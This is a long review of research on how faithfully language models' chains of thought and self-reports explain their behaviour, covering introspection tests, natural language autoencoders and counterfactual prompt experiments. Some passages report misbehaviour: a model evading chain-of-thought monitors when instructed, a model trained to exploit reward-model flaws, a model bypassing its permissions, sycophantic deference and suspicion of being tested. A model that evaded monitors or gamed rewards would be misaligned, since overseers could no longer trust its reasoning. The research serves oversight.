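Newer models' written reasoning may contain less of that information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well its chain of thought can be monitored. At most output lengths, Astra was significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that Astra could evade its monitors, but mainly in tests that instructed it to. These tests show how much Astra can leave out of its written reasoning, which may be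 more than it leaves out in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in seemingly unrelated text, and it thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

### Training models to mention what influenced them

Developers can also reward a chain of thought directly for completeness. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward it for counterfactual simulatability, meaning how much it helps someone predict what the model would do on a changed input. A second model reads the question with a hint, the chain of thought and the answer, then predicts what the first model would answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain of thought to state the hint's role, and training favours the rewritten version over the original.

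In one example, the question is whether it was morally unacceptable to eat a husband's last doughnut, and the user suggests that it was not. The suggestion changed gpt-oss-120b's answer to "no", but before training, the chain of thought did not show this influence. After training, the model first argued for "yes" and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". The training makes the model more open about deferring to the user but does not make it defer less.

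Hase and Potts scored the hint setting by how well a monitor could detect a hint's influence from the text:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

A monitor that detected 40% of the influenced answers and correctly identified 90% of the others as uninfluenced would score √(0.4 × 0.9), or 60%. Without the second factor, a model could score well by saying that every hint it saw had influenced its answer. Training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by about 35 points, and scores also rose for kinds of hint that were not in the training data.

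Gains were much smaller when the changed input was a related question, such as one asking for the least of something instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy then improved by about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets this was because the model's answers had become easier to predict, not because of the text. Training on hints did not help with related questions, nor did training on related questions help with hints. Training on hints also did little for hints against an option, where Qwen3-235B's score rose from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of one. The models seem to have learned to report a certain kind of influence rather than to describe their reasoning in general.

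In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with explanations of a decision. They inserted a word or an opinion into a question, for example changing "Jordan stayed late at the office" to "Jordan secretly stayed late at the office". They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation if the insertion had changed its decision, and for leaving it out if it had not.

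For two models with 8 billion weights, the correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, where 1 means the two always match and 0 means they are unrelated. A correlation of 0.64 would result if the explanations mentioned 41 of 50 insertions that changed the decision and 9 of 50 that did not. The skill carried over to other sets of questions, with a correlation of up to 0.691, but only weakly from one kind of insertion to the other. A Llama model trained on inserted words improved somewhat on opinions, but training on opinions did not help with inserted words. A Qwen model showed no such transfer in either direction.

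Cheah and colleagues also trained models to predict, yes or no, whether an insertion would change their own decision. Training raised the correlation between prediction and result from near zero to over 0.66. But when these models were asked to explain their decisions, they still mostly left out the insertions they could identify as influential.

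## Putting activations into words: self-reports and trained translators

Tests with hints compare a model's written reasoning with changes in its answers. To check what a model writes about its activations, an experimenter needs to know what those activations represent, and one way to know is to add something to them whose meaning is already known.

### Injecting a concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried this in 2025, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for a concept, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on two prompts, such as one with text in capital letters and a control prompt, and subtracted one set from the other. In the test, Lindsey told the model that "thoughts" might have been injected into its activations and asked whether it detected any. Lindsey added the vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question until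 the end of the reply, and added nothing in control trials.

With the vector for capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed what appeared to be an injected thought, which it connected with loudness or shouting. It reported the injection at once, before the vector had changed any text from which the model could have inferred it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named a concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the production models reported an injected thought in 100 control trials, though a model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would also produce no false alarms in 100 trials about 5% of the time.

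Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the state it describes, and does not get its information from the model's own earlier output. The model must also represent that it is in that state before it writes the report. Suppose an experimenter makes the word "love" more likely and asks the model what it is thinking about. The model could begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because that has become the most likely next word. Asking instead whether the model detects anything unusual makes this explanation less likely, because a tendency to write "love" does not directly produce a "yes". Lindsey treats a "yes" as indirect evidence that the model represents its state before reporting it, but did not find the representation itself.

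Even when a report is successful, only part of it is confirmed. Opus 4.1 also described the injected thought as "overly intense", a detail that Lindsey warns may be an embellishment.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply. In its next turn, the model described the word as an accident. But when Lindsey also injected a vector for bread into the activations before that word, the model described it as intended. The model's account of its output therefore depended on its earlier activations. Its description of "bread" as intended was false, since Lindsey had written the word.

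### What the detection amounts to

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the detection test on large open models. The models could detect that something was unusual even when they could not reliably identify it, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete concepts. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (2026), the team tested 821 concepts, and Qwen3-235B flagged up to 53.9% of the injections and Llama 3.1 405B flagged 31.7%, with no false alarms. These rates are not comparable with the 20% for Claude, which counted only detections that also named the concept correctly. Even a correct name may be weak evidence of introspection, because injecting a concept makes a model more likely to mention it whatever the question.

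Models do seem to recover some information about an injected concept. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The model's replies denied any injection, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. The logit lens multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the model's final matrix to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection works in AI, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The information it recovered about which of nine concepts was present rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the model recovered about a third of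 the maximum.

Models may detect more than they report by default. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) increased detection by about 50% by removing directions associated with refusing requests. They also found that this ability to detect comes from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and that it relies on MLP computation spread over several directions.

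Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the models are detecting, because in Lindsey's design "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without any injection. Four open models often labelled these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. The team could not run the test on Claude Opus 4.1, which might have done better.

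Singh and colleagues also argue that even perfect accuracy would not establish introspection in a strong sense. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeded a certain length could detect injections reliably without representing anything about the model's own states. They want evidence of a separate mechanism that represents those states.

This standard is stricter than an explanation requires, because a very simple mechanism would be good enough if its reports were accurate and detailed. The poor identification is a bigger problem, since knowing that something unusual happened does not explain an answer. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reran the main experiments on a wide range of models and called the overall results "fairly messy". Shiller concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection in open models, and that companies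 should have to show that their own models are different.

Reports about states that nobody injected are even harder to check. When a model explains an ordinary error, such as a mistake in code, researchers have no known internal cause to compare with its account. Szeider's test of strain ratings also suggests that the wording of a prompt can change a self-report even when the situation it is supposed to describe stays the same.

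### Does a model read itself better than other models do?

A model has privileged access if it can use information about its own workings that an outside observer with the same evidence cannot. Tests can easily suggest privileged access where there is none. In work by Ji-An and colleagues, models learned from examples to predict labels that the experimenters had calculated from the models' activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them. The classifiers did as well as the models or better. In a similar study, the label described how strongly a model held to a fact, such as the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Gemma 3 27B predicted one version of this label correctly 48% of the time. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 57%.

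A better test of privileged access gives other models the same evidence and training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Llama 3.1 8B. They inserted a feature's direction into an "explainer" model in place of a token's embedding, and trained the explainer to write the feature's existing description, such as "city names". One explainer started as a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and the others started as different models. If the copy learns to describe the features best, that is evidence of privileged access.

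The team tested the explainers on 1,550 features that they had kept out of the training data. A language model scored how closely each new description matched the existing one. The team also tried whole activation vectors, which have no existing descriptions. For these, the score is the correlation between where the vector is active in a text and where the description suggests it should be. Both scores are out of 100:

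| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, inputs aligned beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, inputs not aligned | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the model has privileged access, since the copy beat both Qwen and a much larger Llama model. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier, closely related model with different weights, did just as well as the copy, so the copy's advantage doesn't come from access that only the model itself has.

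Compatible formats explain the scores better. Related models probably represent many features by similar directions, so they can read one another's vectors with little translation, while Qwen has to learn a translation first. Training a projection beforehand to align the two models' activations raised the 70B model's score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8, which supports this explanation. Li and colleagues also report that explainers do better the more they resemble the target. Llama 3.1 8B could describe whole activations fairly well without training, as expected if it already used the same format.

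The test also differs from ordinary self-explanation because the experimenters choose the vector and give it to the explainer. A model explaining its own answer would have to find the relevant activations itself. Training also changes the explainer's weights while the target's stay fixed, so the explainer, which began as a copy of the target, is describing an earlier version of itself.

Li and colleagues found similar advantages when they trained models to predict how an answer would change if someone replaced an activation or removed part of the input, such as a hint. These skills would be useful even if they didn't involve introspection.

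An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, described by Singh and colleagues, gives better evidence of privileged access. Plunkett's team trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different factors, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, no one could have guessed them from the question. But the models may have stored facts about their preferences during training and recalled them later, without observing the computation behind a particular choice.

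### Translating an activation and translating it back

Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?". Training them requires examples with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10% in either direction. Asked about an activation from a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The question can also suggest an answer, so an oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian could guess without using the activation.

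The team's main method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), needs neither questions nor known answers. It consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original vector and ĥ the rebuilt one, the error is the squared distance between them:

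error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

variance explained = 1 − (average error / average error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gave an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's average error were 0.15, the variance explained would be 0.7.

Untrained copies cannot interpret an activation supplied this way, so the verbalizer at first writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to generate guesses, from snippets of text, about what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. They trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave a variance explained of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to better reconstructions, while continuing to train the reconstructor on the same descriptions. The finished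 NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

To test whether the descriptions also became more informative, the team used five tasks in which they could predict what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, although some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task. The descriptions evidently contain information, but a language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so these results can't show that the descriptions reveal anything a reader of the text would miss.

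Editing a description gives a stronger test. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description and edited related words to match. They then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's activation. The change worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common endings. Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the vector might simply have made that word more likely.

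Another edit avoids this problem. The team asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. When the team changed the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded, the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit did not name a number, so it must have acted on something that affects the choice. But the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

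### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early, pre-release versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA descriptions already referred to Russian before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five conversations, each with a different reply language, the descriptions kept mentioning that language long before the model used it.

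Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers then found training data of this kind, which is good independent support for the explanation and traces the behaviour to a correctable cause.

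NLAs can also help find a motive that researchers have planted in a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers. An AI auditor looked for the cause of the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one.

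### A good reconstruction can contain false sentences

The descriptions often include invented details. The one for the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the prompt. The one for a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than names and quotations, and that statements were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens.

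The score applies to the whole description, so training does not remove these errors. Suppose a text is about a Korean dynasty, and the description names the dynasty correctly but adds a king the text never mentions. The false sentence does not lower the score if the king's name has no effect on the reconstruction, and it raises the score if the name brings the reconstruction closer to the original activation. In the team's tests, deleting true statements damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false statements related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones. These differences were too noisy to identify which statements in a particular description were false.

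The two models could also learn to use words in ways that other readers don't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the wording seems to carry little hidden information. But these changes don't test whether the descriptions are true. If a verbalizer always wrote "volcanoes" for texts about cooking, the reconstructor could learn the connection, and the description would work just as well in French.

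*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a similar outcome in practice. An NLA for Qwen2.5-7B whose training began with entirely implausible statements reconstructed activations nearly as well as one that began with plausible statements, but 99.3% of the statements it produced after training were implausible. The plausibility of an NLA's descriptions therefore seems to depend mainly on the guesses that Claude writes for the start of training, and little on the reconstruction score.

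Readers can check statements about a text against the text, but not statements about a model's reasoning. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer but did not. An NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", which the model had not written. To test whether such statements reflect anything real, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. In every evaluation, signs that the model suspected a test became less frequent or stayed the same. Such changes support comparisons between conditions, but they don't show that any single sentence is reliable, since a verbalizer could still infer something plausible that the activation does not contain.

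### What a model can report at all

Some activations may be beyond the reach of self-reports altogether. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the ones that a Claude model can put into words. They used a refinement of the logit lens, which assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. Their Jacobian lens instead measures how a small change at one layer affects the final residual stream, both at the same position in the text and at later ones:

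J = average of ∂(final residual stream) / ∂(residual stream at this layer)

The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying J by the model's final matrix gives a direction for every token. Moving an activation along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write that token now or later. A representation of a spider might make "8" more likely in a question about legs and "web" more likely in a question about homes. Averaging across many prompts largely cancels these context-specific effects and leaves the general effect of making "spider" more likely.

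When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the model's middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. "Spider" has the same role as "Texas" in the Dallas prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of two-step questions.

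At any one time, only about 25 of these directions are clearly active. The team uses the term "J-space component" for the part of an activation that a few of these directions can describe. This component accounts for at most 10% of the variance of the activations.

To test whether reports depend on this component, they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They made a vector for each concept from the model's activations on a prompt asking it to talk about that concept, then split the vector into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component held only 6 to 7% of the variance. They then tried to replace the model's choice with another item, using one part of the vectors at a time, with both parts scaled to the same strength. The new item entered the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials when they used the J-space component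 and in 5% when they used the remainder. The remainder's small effect disappeared when they held the relevant J-space values fixed.

The J-space component's effect on reports is unsurprising, since the lens selects directions for their effect on words. The remainder's weak effect is more informative, because the remainder contains most of the model's representation of a concept yet hardly affects what the model reports, except by changing the J-space.

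Information outside the J-space can still affect behaviour. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it must track the number of characters to break each line in the right place. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this. When Gurnee and colleagues changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties, the line still broke in the same place. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. The same change made it answer 65.

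A question can therefore bring information into the J-space that was not there while the model did the task. The answer "46" may be accurate, but it does not show that the model had a reportable count when it broke the line. The same could be true of addition. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, so the intermediate results were reportable, but the steps that produced 21 may not have been. This might help explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote about carrying the 1, but nobody seems to have checked whether its two paths for adding 36 and 59 lie outside the J-space.

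The lens also helps explain some of the wrong answers in injection tests. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that a thought might have been implanted, and they wrote the start of its reply so that it claimed to have detected one. When nothing was injected, the model was most likely to name "elephant", which had already appeared in the lens while the model was reading the question. When they instead injected the direction for "lightning" at that point, the model reported lightning. A false report of an injected thought can therefore reflect something the model did represent. This might be why the open models guessed common, concrete concepts, although Lederman and Mahowald used other models and a different setup.

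The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small selection of its information widely available for uses such as speech and reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison with consciousness in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but the results about reports don't depend on that comparison.

The boundary of the J-space is only approximate. The Jacobian lens covers concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, so the model could still be able to report a concept that the lens misses. An NLA receives the whole activation and can use as many words as necessary, so it might describe more than the model can report. But it starts as a copy of the same model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it may be unable to express some of what the activation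 contains. For instance, it might fail to describe the trigger for a hidden behaviour that other interpretability methods can detect.

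## A coding mistake explained by changing the prompt

A simpler way to explain a model's reply is to change the prompt and see whether the reply changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, give the example of a coding mistake by Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. The prompt asked it to explain a 50-line animation script containing the function

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

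Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), random × 10 is always below 10, so rounding it down gives a whole number from 0 to 9. Adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, the model treated "max" as the upper limit, for example by giving the range as 2 to 9.

An AI agent working for the team then renamed max and min to a and b, and the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. It also tried other changes:

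| Change to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| max and min become a and b | 3% |
| Only max becomes a | 17% |
| Only min becomes offset | 7% |
| max and min become multiplier and offset | 10% |
| max and min become range and offset | 20% |
| max and min become upper and lower | 57% |
| The function appears without the rest of the script | 93% |
| A comment explains what max and min do | 73% |
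| The user asks the model to find bugs | 43% |

Renaming the parameters doesn't change what the function computes, so the names must cause most of the mistakes. Like replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland", this experiment explains an answer by showing what would have changed it, without using weights or activations.

Replacing only "max" or only "min" removes most of the errors, so the pair seems to mislead the model. The names "upper" and "lower" also cause many errors, so the problem is not specific to "max" and "min". The model does no better when given the function alone, so the rest of the script is not causing the errors.

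In its write-up, the agent also rejects the idea that the model avoided mentioning a bug to stay helpful. This rejection seems too strong, because asking the model to find bugs halved the error rate.

### Explanations as predictions

Researchers can test such an explanation by using it to predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. If misleading names cause the mistake, neutral names should prevent it. An explanation that leads to accurate predictions of this kind has high counterfactual simulatability, which Hase and Potts rewarded in training. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply this test to explanations that models write in their own words. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, it is right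 about penguins, but its explanation misled the reader about how it answers such questions.

Chen and colleagues measure the precision of an explanation:

precision = changed questions the model answers as expected / changed questions for which the explanation implies an answer

Suppose someone writes ten changed questions, the explanation implies an answer to eight of them, and the model gives the implied answer to six of those eight. The explanation's precision is 6/8, or 75%. A second measure, generality, is higher when the eight questions differ more from one another.

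In one test, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Morocco seldom eat pork, but it then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. For yes/no questions, the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, and more plausible explanations were not more precise.

Chen and colleagues also point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful explanation of its behaviour, because they reproduce every output, but they hardly help a person predict anything.

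### From surprising replies to tested claims

Karvonen and colleagues found the randomNum mistake with an automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. **Screen.** An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It writes a yes/no question for recognising that behaviour.
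3. **Experiment.** The investigator runs about 10 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model answers the yes/no question for every response.
4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the pipeline keeps investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

The causes it finds vary. In one case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy.

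Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, so they judge truth only by the measured results of the experiments. They turn these results into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard everything in between. The gap is useful because, with only 30 responses for each version, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 10 points. Renaming the parameters to a and b changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit counts as true. The request to find bugs changed it by about 43 points, which falls between the two thresholds, so that claim is discarded.

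Three filters remove more claims. The first drops behaviour with only a vague cause, such as a combination of story elements that leads a model to choose a certain name for a character. The second drops edits whose effect another agent could not reproduce from a description, and the third drops edits that changed more than one thing. The filters, together with balancing the numbers of true and false claims, reduced the set for Gemma from 4,433 to 1,294.

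### Reading activations gave no advantage

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three of the tools for interpreting activations: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and sparse autoencoders. A predictor model read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also query one of the tools up to five times.

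The score, called AUROC, is the chance that the predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. These are the results for claims about Gemma:

| Predictor has access to | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
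| Conversation and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B and for the unfiltered set of claims. The team also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help.

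The predictors did take the tools into account. Karvonen and colleagues report that for the randomNum mistake, the NLA described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor identify the cause. In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

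Overall, the NLA made Opus 4.8 more likely to predict no effect. Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

### Why the tools did not help

The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they almost never connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues examined the NLA's output for 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. They found an explicit statement that the relevant part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only three of them, or 0.6%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But the predictor could get nearly all of this information from the conversation, and adding the clues to its estimates raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

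The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find behaviour that researchers planted by fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples). Planted behaviour often leaves traces in the activations that don't come from the prompt. If researchers have trained a model to hide a secret word, for instance, an auditor can look for active concepts that appear nowhere in the text. By contrast, the cause of the randomNum mistake is two words in the prompt, which anyone can see but which are hard to recognise as important.

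Karvonen and colleagues also question whether NLAs are needed to think of possible causes. They gave two older Claude models descriptions of four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained using NLAs, including the replies in Russian. For every behaviour, each model had the right cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Karvonen's team knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

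The negative result applies only to reading activations. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictors change activations, because that would come close to running the experiment they were meant to predict. The test therefore excluded interventions like those that confirmed the "Texas" step in the Dallas example, as well as methods based on weights or circuits. Some results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so it is unclear how much better any predictor could have done.

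In a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, co-author Samuel Marks calls this a fair test that the tools could have passed, but not the strongest case for them. Marks expects them to be most useful where experiments with prompts are impractical. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm only because it suspects it is being tested, and writing a scenario realistic enough to remove that suspicion is very difficult.

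This is a reasonable defence, but in such cases nobody can easily check the tool's output either. For example, Anthropic has used these tools to support the claim that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it thought this was illegitimate, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that, for now, these tools provide only "suggestive evidence" for causal claims.

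### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on investigations by Claude Opus, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on investigations it had run on itself. Both models got better at judging new claims, including claims from a different source of conversations. The models predicted their own behaviour about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations.

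The skill carried over to planted hints, although the training data had not targeted them. Before training, Qwen3-8B nearly always answered that its reply would change if the user's opinion were removed from the prompt. After training, it gave this answer in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not. The skill transferred more broadly than Hase and Potts or Cheah and colleagues found, perhaps because the training examples were more varied. The larger model became better at ranking the cases but still answered that its reply would change in only 11% of those where the opinion had mattered.

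These predictions have little practical use, since anyone who can run the model can try the edit. A model that could propose the cause itself would be more useful, but training on full explanations gave mixed results. The explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones, because they were confident, specific and often wrong.

The training does not seem to have given the models privileged access to their own workings. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical claims about Qwen, and then did the same with claims about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted the behaviour as well as the model the claims described. Li and colleagues had found that the same two models had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour in experiments with planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues are uncertain why the results differ. They suggest that the advantage may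 be fragile, or may need more training data to appear when the behaviour is so varied.

### Explanations that improve predictions

Ordinary self-explanations do better when the decisions are simpler. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model gave an answer and explained it. Five predictor models then guessed what that model would answer for a similar case, usually a real record that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it.

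Mayne and colleagues measure the benefit as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 100% means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0% means they did not help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse. Explanations from Gemma 3 4B raised accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%, which is 10.8 of a possible 29.6 points. This gain of 36.5% was the highest of the 18. The lowest was 11.0%, for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B. Very small models had the least helpful explanations, but among commercial models there was no clear trend with size.

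These gains don't necessarily come from information that only the model has. Without explanations, the predictors too often predicted that the answer would change. When it stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without an explanation and 18% with one. A plausible explanation from any source might have a similar effect.

Mayne and colleagues checked this by substituting an explanation from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were better for every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain, which the team takes as evidence of privileged access. But the substitutes still achieved 88 to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit did not depend on self-knowledge. The remaining advantage is weaker evidence of privileged access than it looks, because the other model was explaining its own decision and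 had not learned anything about the first model's behaviour. The advantage disappeared in Karvonen and colleagues' test, where both models had the same evidence.

Some explanations were seriously misleading. In roughly 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong even though they had the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so the predictors would have done better without its explanations.

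Untrained models' explanations did not help in CHIVE, and the results probably differ because the behaviour is of a different kind. A patient record has a short list of details, and an explanation can name the ones that matter. CHIVE selects behaviour that another model found surprising, so the most obvious reasons are less likely to be right. When Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of 14 shows, its chain of thought cited the show's popularity. But the model chose it in all 30 responses when the show was first in the list and in only 4 of 30 when the show was last.

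Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that both people and language models predicted a model's answers to yes/no questions more accurately when they saw its explanations. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points when a weaker model made the predictions and about 15 when a stronger one did. Explanations written after the answer helped slightly more than chains of thought written before it. An explanation can therefore be just as useful for predicting a model's next answer even if it played no part in producing the last one.

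### Asking a model how to change its own answer

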